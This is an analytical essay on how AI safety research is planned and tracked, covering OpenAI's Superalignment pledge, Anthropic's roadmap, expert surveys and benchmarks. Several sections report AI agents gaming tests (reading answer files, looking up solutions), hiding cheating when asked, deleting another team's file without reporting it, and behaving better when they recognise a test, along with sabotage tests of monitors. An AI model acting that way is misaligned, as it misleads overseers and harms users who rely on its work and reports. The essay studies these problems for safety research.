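OpenAI made a much bigger promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

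The two leaders had a plan. They would build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to run it and let it do much of the remaining research. Getting there would take three steps:

1. Find a training method that works on tasks too hard for people to judge.
2. Check the resulting model by searching for bad behaviour and examining its inner workings.
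3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI even said that a solution would count as success only if its evidence and arguments convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. This would have left the final judgement to people outside OpenAI, though it set no numerical threshold.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves. It used a model of about GPT-2's ability in place of the human supervisor and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on that model's often mistaken labels. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. It worked less well on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants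 for outside researchers.

In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board members who dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that their team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other groups.

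Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* soon afterwards that the team had never come close to getting its 20% of computing power. People who knew the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, and that staff never learned how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant a fifth every year, a twentieth a year for four years, or very little until the end of the four years.

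A second problem with the pledge's wording was that OpenAI had promised 20% of only the computing power it owned or had on order in July 2023. If its computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

| Test | AISI's agenda and fund | ARIA's TA2, second phase | DeepMind's approach | Anthropic's list | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | No dates | Milestones, to be settled with the winner | None dated | None | Four years, loose measure |
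| Owners | Teams and grant holders | One team | The company as a whole | None | Two named leaders |
| Order | Partly, through safety cases | Yes | Two lines of defence | No | Three steps |
| Resources | Over £27 million for outsiders | £18 million | Not stated | Not stated | 20% of secured computing power |
| Progress tracking | Tests of AI, review of achievements | Quarterly, to ARIA | No regular comparison | No regular comparison | Papers, but no accounts |

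No other document in the table does better than Superalignment, the only one of the five to set a target year for solving the problem. The project ended anyway, so the tests can't predict whether a project will survive. No planning document could have protected Sutskever from the consequences of the fight over Altman, and that fight might have ended the project even if the team had received all the computing power it wanted.

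The compute shortage is more instructive. Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the target but didn't control the compute, and the people who could make the project fail had never signed it. The pledge also needed a unit and a schedule. If OpenAI had promised a number of chip-hours each quarter and published what the team received, outsiders would have seen the shortfall by the end of 2023, rather than learning of it after people resigned and talked to reporters.

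The team also had no results due before its deadline of July 2027, which has not yet arrived. So when the team broke up, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its research was ahead of schedule or behind.

### The dates OpenAI has met

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set its next dated research goals, both for automating its own work: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company met the first goal on time and is making strong progress towards the second.

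OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows people to step in. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal. It could fairly say that it had, but that claim would have been hard to disprove.

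In August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of human labour. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company published in November, includes success rates for tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates for two task lengths.

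| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. The agents are also expensive. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the median researcher's use at list prices rose from about $600 a day in August to $2,400 in the November report, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

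These figures are estimates, since OpenAI uses an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded. But this is regular progress tracking, with an owner, a date for the next goal and the same measure reported months apart, similar to what chip engineers used in 2005. OpenAI wants governments to require that it and its competitors publish their progress this way.

OpenAI has set no matching date for safety, and writes in the September post that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast that AI would make significant scientific discoveries from 2028, but said only that aligning superintelligence needs more technical work. On the day of the September post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at full speed,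 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

OpenAI points out that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, which was the central idea of Superalignment. The deadline is now for building the researcher rather than for solving alignment.

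Alignment is harder to score than coding, but this doesn't excuse every omission. In August OpenAI restricted experiments on its most capable class of models for security reasons. It reported that computing power for that class then fell by 59.2% in a week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. A company that keeps such detailed records could also publish how much computing power its safety researchers get, which would have settled the argument over the 20%.

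### Safety goals with dates

Anthropic has come closest to stating safety goals in the form OpenAI uses for its automation goals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous models, has a section on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals cover security, alignment, safeguards and public policy.

Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways past the filters that stop people using Claude to make chemical and biological weapons. One of its goals, dated 19 February 2026, was to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found jailbreaks at least as well as all of those outsiders together. It said it would judge this in a report comparing the two sets of findings. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, because this was a research problem and progress was hard to predict.

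Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is a proper milestone, with a measure, a date, an owner and a published result, for a problem that nobody knew for certain how to solve. It is also fairly narrow. Finding more holes in a filter helps Anthropic repair them, but the goal didn't limit how many could remain.

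Anthropic has postponed or dropped other goals. In May 2026 it moved the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff and money for another goal. On the same day it dropped a goal on data retention, explaining that a separate deadline would not help the work. A public log records both decisions. The latest version, from October, includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

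The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic calls the items on its roadmap "public goals" and not "commitments", and he finds little there likely to stop the company doing what it would have done anyway. This is a fair criticism of a safety policy, which ought to constrain the company that wrote it, but it matters less for a research roadmap. The chip industry's targets weren't binding either, but competition enforced them, whereas it's not clear who would punish Anthropic for meeting an alignment goal late.

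Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a more ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal has a deadline and a company responsible for meeting it, and it concerns one of the field's central questions. But nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell when researchers have found most of them.

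Targets are easier to set for specific, known faults. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but says researchers can already measure common failures such as deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked on ten of these in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. For each failure, they had AI agents search the literature, propose a training method and try it on a model. They scored the result by how much it closed the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score.

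The best of the agents' methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and also worked on larger models and on tests that the agents hadn't trained for. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Any company could use this score to set a dated goal, such as closing 80% of the gap on deception by the end of 2027, as long as someone outside the company kept a fresh test unused until then. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and contrast them with problems such as overseeing work that people can't judge, which was the first step in Superalignment's plan.

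## Surveys of experts: is there enough agreement to rank?

A single organisation can rank its own tasks, but a roadmap for the whole field needs a ranking that rival organisations share. The surveys so far suggest that experts largely agree on which research is worth doing but agree much less on what should come first.

### Fifty-three experts and 105 research areas

The most direct attempt to rank research priorities comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, don't rank research directions. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, starting from the 2024 survey of open problems by Anwar and colleagues, and revised the list after consulting about 15 experts.

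They looked for respondents mainly among researchers whose papers they had chosen to illustrate each area. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked at universities, and most of the others at companies or non-profits. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know well.

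For each area, they rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

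O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either scale, which left 76.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
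| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
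| 74 | Why oversized networks still learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Built-in biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The geometry of the training process | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Experts rated practical testing and monitoring highest and mathematical theory about how neural networks learn lowest. The wording of the questions explains part of this, because a theory that needs ten years of work is unlikely to show measurable progress in two. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put such research at a disadvantage. They list separately the areas that experts considered important but too hard to advance with $10 million, most of which involve securing models and the hardware they run on.

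### How one score arises

Forecasting new abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. The four people who rated its tractability gave it an average of 4.25, so its score is 5 × 4.25 = 21.25.

So at least one person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had marked its importance "neutral", its average importance rating would have fallen to 4.5 and its score to 19.13, which would have put it in joint fourth place. A "strongly disagree" would have cut the score to 17.00 and put the area in joint fourteenth place.

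The result for the oversight of agents is sturdier, with nine ratings on each scale. One more "neutral" rating for importance would have lowered its score from 19.70 to 19.00 and moved it down one place. The result for detecting hidden abilities, as when a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, has the best support. The published average and variance for its tractability are possible only if twelve people agreed that $10 million would bring measurable progress and four strongly agreed.

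Most areas had far fewer ratings than that. The average was 5.2 assessments per area, and even the low marks for theory came from only three people per area. O'Brien and colleagues tell readers to treat the results as "directional", which seems right. The survey is decent evidence that experts wanted more testing and monitoring, but it doesn't justify funding the second-ranked area ahead of the fifth.

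The 29 missing areas could also mislead readers, because a missing area may still be important. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as testing how well AI can automate AI research. OpenAI now measures this ability, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for better ways to track it.

Respondents may also have favoured their own specialities. The way O'Brien and colleagues recruited people made this likely, and they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous.

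### Disagreements beneath the scores

Experts can explain their reasoning in an interview better than in a rating from 1 to 5. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews that McLean conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean found the field more divided on basic questions than outsiders might think. Seven of the experts more or less accepted the classic story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control from people, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different.

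McLean also asked which research would do most to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six votes, but two people spoke against it. Four people favoured "black-box" evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four favoured governance research.

The experts' reasons are more useful than their votes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered interpretability essential because he thought no other method could robustly rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might require breakthroughs that would take too long. They disagreed partly about how much certainty is enough and how long the field has, so a better experiment on interpretability would settle only some of their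 disagreement.

Other interviewees differed about what they were trying to prevent. Nora Belrose worried more about extreme inequality than about an AI takeover, so she supported open-source AI as a way to spread the technology's benefits. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source models as an existential threat. These two would rank research on restricting such models very differently. Industrial roadmapping avoids this difficulty by having participants agree on the product before they discuss technologies.

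The interviews are old, and McLean warns against reading too much into the counts. The sample wasn't representative, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early safety organisation, was available. Not every topic came up in every interview, so six votes for interpretability don't mean that eleven people rejected it.

A year later, O'Brien and colleagues found a more specific split over interpretability. Experts agreed on the value of checking and applying interpretability methods, which ranked 13th, but disagreed sharply about analysing models feature by feature and circuit by circuit, which ranked 60th. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The disagreement was therefore an early sign of trouble, though at most eight people rated each area.

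### Important is not the same as first

Of the 76 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 40 averaged at least 4 ("agree") for importance, and only eight averaged below the neutral mark of 3. Respondents could rate so many areas highly because a high mark for one didn't require a lower mark for another. Someone with a limited budget has to decide which of the 40 can wait, and two people who gave identical marks could easily decide differently.

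A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 to prioritize risks rather than research. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the spread of answers and other participants' anonymous reasons, and can revise their own answers.

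On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The five risks rated most severe were almost tied, with averages between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Random choice would have put each risk on 12.5% of them, so there was limited agreement.

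The comment rounds behind the Singapore Consensus worked like the question about importance, so contributors could agree on a list of priorities while disagreeing about their order. To get a ranking, the organisers would have to make contributors choose, for example by giving each person 100 points to divide among the 21 topics.

Even a good ranking by importance and tractability wouldn't show which work has to happen first. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents, who judged each area separately, ranked tests of whether a model can help with weapons second and the detection of hidden abilities sixth. But a weapons test is unreliable if the model can deliberately fail it, so a planner might start with detecting hidden abilities.

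### Averages and minority views

An average can also hide an approach that only a few experts believe in, and those few may be right. AI architectures designed so that engineers can prove they are safe, the family of ideas behind ARIA's "gatekeeper", came 45th with a score of 13.06. This approach had the widest spread of opinion in the survey, although its average of 3.92 for importance looks like mild approval. The average and variance imply that at least seven of its twelve raters gave it a 5 for importance and at least three gave it a 1 or a 2.

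The area just above it, controlling access to models, has the same score to two decimal places. Its importance averaged 4.75 and its tractability 2.75, so experts considered the problem serious but doubted that $10 million would do much about it. A funder with $100 million should probably reconsider access control, but more money wouldn't resolve the dispute over whether provable safety matters.

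There are good reasons to protect minority views in this field. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), alignment researchers doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Majority opinion can also change quickly. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, recalled that many people had recently expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, before attention moved to language models.

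The obvious remedy is to publish the spread along with the average. O'Brien and colleagues do so for the areas with the most and least agreement. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, from the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, go further in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which covers only security, including protecting models from theft. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of 68 possible projects. The tables of top projects use a column shaded from white to red to show how much the experts disagreed, and an appendix gives the numbers.

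A US strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, but experts' ratings of it had a standard deviation of 1.12 on the original five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all the projects. Hardware that protects a model while it is running ranked fourth, but with a standard deviation of only 0.52, so a cautious funder might reasonably prefer it.

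Gekker and colleagues also gave extra weight to enthusiasm. They converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. If ten experts all give a project a 4, it scores 10. If three of them raise their rating to 5, it scores 37, whereas the average on the original scale would rise from 4.0 to 4.3. This helps an approach with a few passionate supporters, but it gives a lot of power to anyone with a stake in the result. Staff at Irregular, which sells security audits and attack testing, helped design the method, and the agenda recommends both services. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

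### What a ranking leaves open

The order also depends on whether projects are ranked by importance or by cost-effectiveness. To estimate cost-effectiveness, Gekker and colleagues had seven more experts rate the effort each project would take. They then divided each project's importance by its effort and by one plus the number of similar projects already under way. An online collection of security guides ranked first, though it scored only 8.75 for importance, against 46.89 for the deterrence strategy. The published top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness share only two entries.

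A survey also can't assign the work to anyone. Saeri and colleagues asked who should deal with each risk, and the experts mostly named the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, but none of them accepted a task as a result. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work, so a company willing to act on the answers would still have to decide what to do.

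Expert support doesn't determine whether a ranking is right, but part of O'Brien and colleagues' ranking can be checked. Each tractability rating is a prediction about what $10 million would achieve in two years. In 2027, someone could find the areas that received roughly that much after the survey closed in March 2025 and check whether those rated more tractable had made more progress. The survey also asked respondents how to measure progress in each area, and their answers would be a good starting point for choosing measures.

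## Counting and measuring the field

People who write AI safety priority documents rarely go back to compare results with them, but outsiders could. Some already count papers, researchers and organisations, and others test how AI systems behave. The counts don't measure whether the research worked, and while the tests can show that a system has improved, they can't show that safety research improved it.

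### Counting papers and people

The fullest count is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research. It is the third in a yearly series and covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers searched for papers that mention AI safety or alignment in the title or abstract, followed about 120 researchers, and went through forum posts, blogs and conference pages, which gave them more than 3,000 links. A language model did a first sort but missed things, so people went over the links by hand. They ended up with about 800, arranged them into roughly 70 lines of research, and spent about two hours on each line.

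A typical entry has a summary and a "theory of change", which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. It names some of the researchers and funders, links to critiques, and lists the year's papers. The reviewers also guess at which levels of alignment difficulty the work would matter, since some methods would help only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

The 2023 edition had about 200 links and the 2024 edition about 300. Arb Research says the count then jumped to 800 because the reviewers looked harder and the field grew. It estimates the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the increase probably came from the search.

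The figures for people and money are rougher still. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 staff "in some sense" refine models after their main training. A small group listed in 2024 as having 1 to 10 full-time researchers put its own number at 2. The reviewers name funders but don't add up what they spent.

The number of papers is a poor guide to progress. In the 2025 review, sparse coding, which tries to split a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features, had 44 outputs. Work on making open-weight models harder to misuse had 5, and "pragmatic interpretability", which uses simpler tools on immediate safety problems, had 3. A funder who chose by number of outputs would have backed sparse coding just as Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from the larger project that sparse coding was part of.

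The nearest thing to a record of results is the reviewers' "Graveyard", a list of research known to be inactive. The reviewers also move work with no public output that year to the bottom of the review. This is more follow-up than the Singapore contributors give their own priorities. But work can stop because it succeeded, because companies took it over, or because one researcher changed jobs, and a funder would want to know which. The notes on companies are also useful. Under OpenAI, the reviewers record that Superalignment has no named successor and that the company has no public alignment agenda.

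However, the review leaves out misuse, policy, security and society's resilience, so it misses much of what the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls critical.

Michael Dickens's 2025 landscape analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, mentions 34 areas and 77 organisations in its summary, but it covers only part of the field. The original plan was broader, but Dickens had three months and narrowed it to two subjects: campaigning for policies that reduce the risk of extinction, and making sure that advanced AI is good for animals. For each project idea, Dickens notes how it would help, who is already working on it, and the arguments for and against. Dickens did not analyse technical research in this way, because it was better funded and other people were better placed to find its gaps.

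The analysis is therefore little use for checking technical priorities, but it is relevant to how funding should be divided. In its summary, Rethink Priorities gives a quick estimate that getting safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens admits to having made no serious attempt to measure the two. If the figure is roughly right, it fits the Singapore contributors' complaint that companies aren't using existing methods.

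### What to measure, and who should do it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Several of these measures reappear in the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

Much of the proposal concerns the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. This gap can't be measured directly, so Chan and colleagues suggest several indirect measures. For example, a company could record what share of its AI-written code and analysis is defective, and sort the results by how closely people supervised the work. If defects become more common at the same level of supervision, the AI systems need more supervision.

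A company could also build a sealed copy of its research environment, tell a model to sabotage experiments there, and count how often its monitors catch the model. This tests the monitors but doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Most priority documents stop at "further work is needed", but Chan and colleagues divide up the job:

- Companies should find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research on capabilities. They should also track how oversight is changing and how much of the research AI really does.
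- Governments should set up confidential reporting of sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.
- Outside groups, such as non-profits, should estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, and build the surveys and time-tracking software that companies would need.

They also discuss how feasible each measure is, what could distort it and how sensitive the results would be. For instance, testing models on research tasks is easy, while testing the monitors is fairly hard. This is closer to a work plan than anything in the Singapore reports, though it names kinds of organisation rather than particular ones and has no dates or target levels.

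The first job on the companies' list matters most here because the organisers of the 2026 Singapore meeting wanted safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Companies could start by testing models on both safety and capabilities research tasks, and by asking staff on different teams how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues suspect that AI will help safety research less because safety is harder to measure. An AI system that does research needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, and bad results can look good if models hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI already publishes its agents' success rates by length of task and kind of work, so comparing safety teams with everyone else would be a modest addition.

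### Cheating rates, model by model

Other organisations measure the AI systems themselves. AISI's estimate of a fortyfold improvement in safeguards came from comparing just two models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. They cover topics such as help with chemical weapons, flattery, and attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

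One benchmark measures reward hacking, one of the problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

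Gray Swan scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian-language news item, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
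| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Outsiders can now compare companies on the problem, ten years after researchers first listed it. If Gray Swan runs the same scenarios on the models of December 2027, outsiders will also be able to compare results across years. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. It also publishes a log of changes, which should help readers spot when results from a new version of a test can't be compared with earlier ones.

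The safeguard scores measure single jailbreak attempts, so they can understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. One attempt gets help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time, and from Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If each attempt were independent, someone attacking Astra would have an even chance of success by the 24th try and a 95% chance by the 100th. A target of "under 3%" would therefore mean little without a limit on the number of tries, which a developer might impose by closing the accounts of people who keep attacking.

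Cheating rates also vary widely from test to test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave hacking tasks to five leading models and all five cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger experiment by the security company Dreadnode, with 22 models, 23 hacking tasks and three versions of the instructions. People or software then had to decide whether each of the 1,518 attempts was honest.

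On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks under the ordinary instructions, but 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The models looked up published solutions or read answer files in the testing system. An earlier audit had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in the models and in the auditors' diligence may each explain part of the gap.

The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A roadmap that called for "cheating below 5%" would have to specify the tasks, the instructions and who reads the logs, because otherwise a company could meet the target by choosing an easier test.

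### When scores rise by themselves

Even a well-specified safety score can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research, as Richard Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected results for dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then reduced each model's results to one capability score, using the statistical combination of tests that best captures how the models differ, and checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

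Scores on many benchmarks were closely related to how capable the model was. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore improve both scores just by training a bigger model. Scores on some tests of social bias were only weakly related to capability. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

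The choice of formula for scoring calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also mattered. The popular Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it improved as models became more capable, while a narrower measure of calibration error mostly did not. Two teams working on the same problem could therefore pick different formulas and disagree about whether the field was making progress.

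A score that rises with capability can still reflect a real benefit, such as a model repeating fewer misconceptions. But a funder with limited money should care why the score improved, because an improvement that is coming anyway doesn't need a grant. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

Someone should run the same check on the new cheating rates. The lowest rates belong to recent models from two of the strongest developers, which could mean that these companies train their models to be honest, or just that better models can do more of the tasks without cheating. Much of the necessary data is already available, because Gray Swan also uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures models' general ability. With 20 models, the answer would be rough but still better than a guess.

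A different problem is that models are getting better at recognising tests, which Chan and colleagues list among the limits of their own measures. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured cheating rate is 5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1%. That looks like an 80% improvement, but users see as much cheating as before. Keeping the test questions private doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test it hasn't seen before.

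Reports from real use avoid that problem but have others. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is an online collection of 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm, and 1,468 as negligible. Nobody has verified the reports. It is also unknown how many jobs the agents completed without trouble, so a rise in incidents could mean more users, or more users who complain. A mandatory reporting scheme could provide verification and the total number of jobs.

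### One row of a roadmap

Some of the Singapore entries could still become proper targets. The entry on open-weight models that resist harmful retraining is a good candidate because it already contains a number. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further and may bring the knowledge back. Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's internal settings. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the best removal methods withstand only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

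According to *TamperBench* (2026), inventors of defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of tampering, but they choose their own attacks and measures of success. This is why testing by outsiders matters. *TamperBench* introduces the first shared benchmark and toolkit for testing open-weight models against tampering, which is the first thing a roadmap would need.

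Here is the entry as a row in the style of the chip industry's tables. An asterisk marks everything invented.

| Requirement | Published baseline | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of harmful retraining withstood, in outside tests | Several hundred | 1,000* (yellow*) | 3,000* (yellow*) | 10,000* (red*) | 30,000* (red*) | AISI* for the test, model developers* for the result |

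Only the requirement and the baseline come from evidence. The targets roughly triple each year, but nothing in the research supports that rate. The chip planners could extend a trend that had held for decades, whereas the only data point here is a vague "several hundred". The 10,000 figure has some logic, because it is in the range that inventors of defences already report. In effect, the target is for those claims to hold up under independent testing by 2029.

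The colours are guesses too, but they have some basis. In one experiment, researchers filtered information about biological hazards out of the training data, which made the model more than ten times as resistant as methods applied after training did. Ten times several hundred is several thousand, enough for the 2027 and 2028 targets, so those cells are yellow, meaning a solution is known but needs development. Nobody yet knows which other kinds of knowledge filtering works for, or how to do it well on a very large scale. The cells after 2028 are red.

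Engineers would want the test to specify the type of dangerous knowledge and the range of attacks. It would also have to require that the model stay useful, since a model that could no longer read would be hard to retrain too. Steps are an awkward unit because one step can involve much more computing than another. The attacker's cost in money would be a better measure, but it would also raise the question of how much resistance is enough, which the row doesn't address. If a well-funded group can easily afford 30,000 steps, the field could meet every target and still not stop that group.

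The baseline also describes research methods, whereas the chip industry counted only what companies had in production. If the baseline covered only released models, the cell would probably be blank, because developers rarely test how their models behave after someone deliberately retrains them to be harmful.

Ownership is the weakest part of the row. AISI could plausibly run the test, since it already funds research on removing knowledge from models, according to Arb Research. Getting developers to take part is harder because they work in several countries and compete to release models quickly. Arb Research writes that Chinese companies publish their models as soon as training finishes. Chip suppliers met the industry's dates because their customers needed the equipment, but someone who downloads a free model has little reason to ask for one that resists retraining, and may prefer one that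 doesn't.

Even so, the row would be useful because a reader in December 2027 could check whether any method had survived 1,000 steps. If none had, the planners would have to explain why or change the number.

### Interpretability doesn't fit

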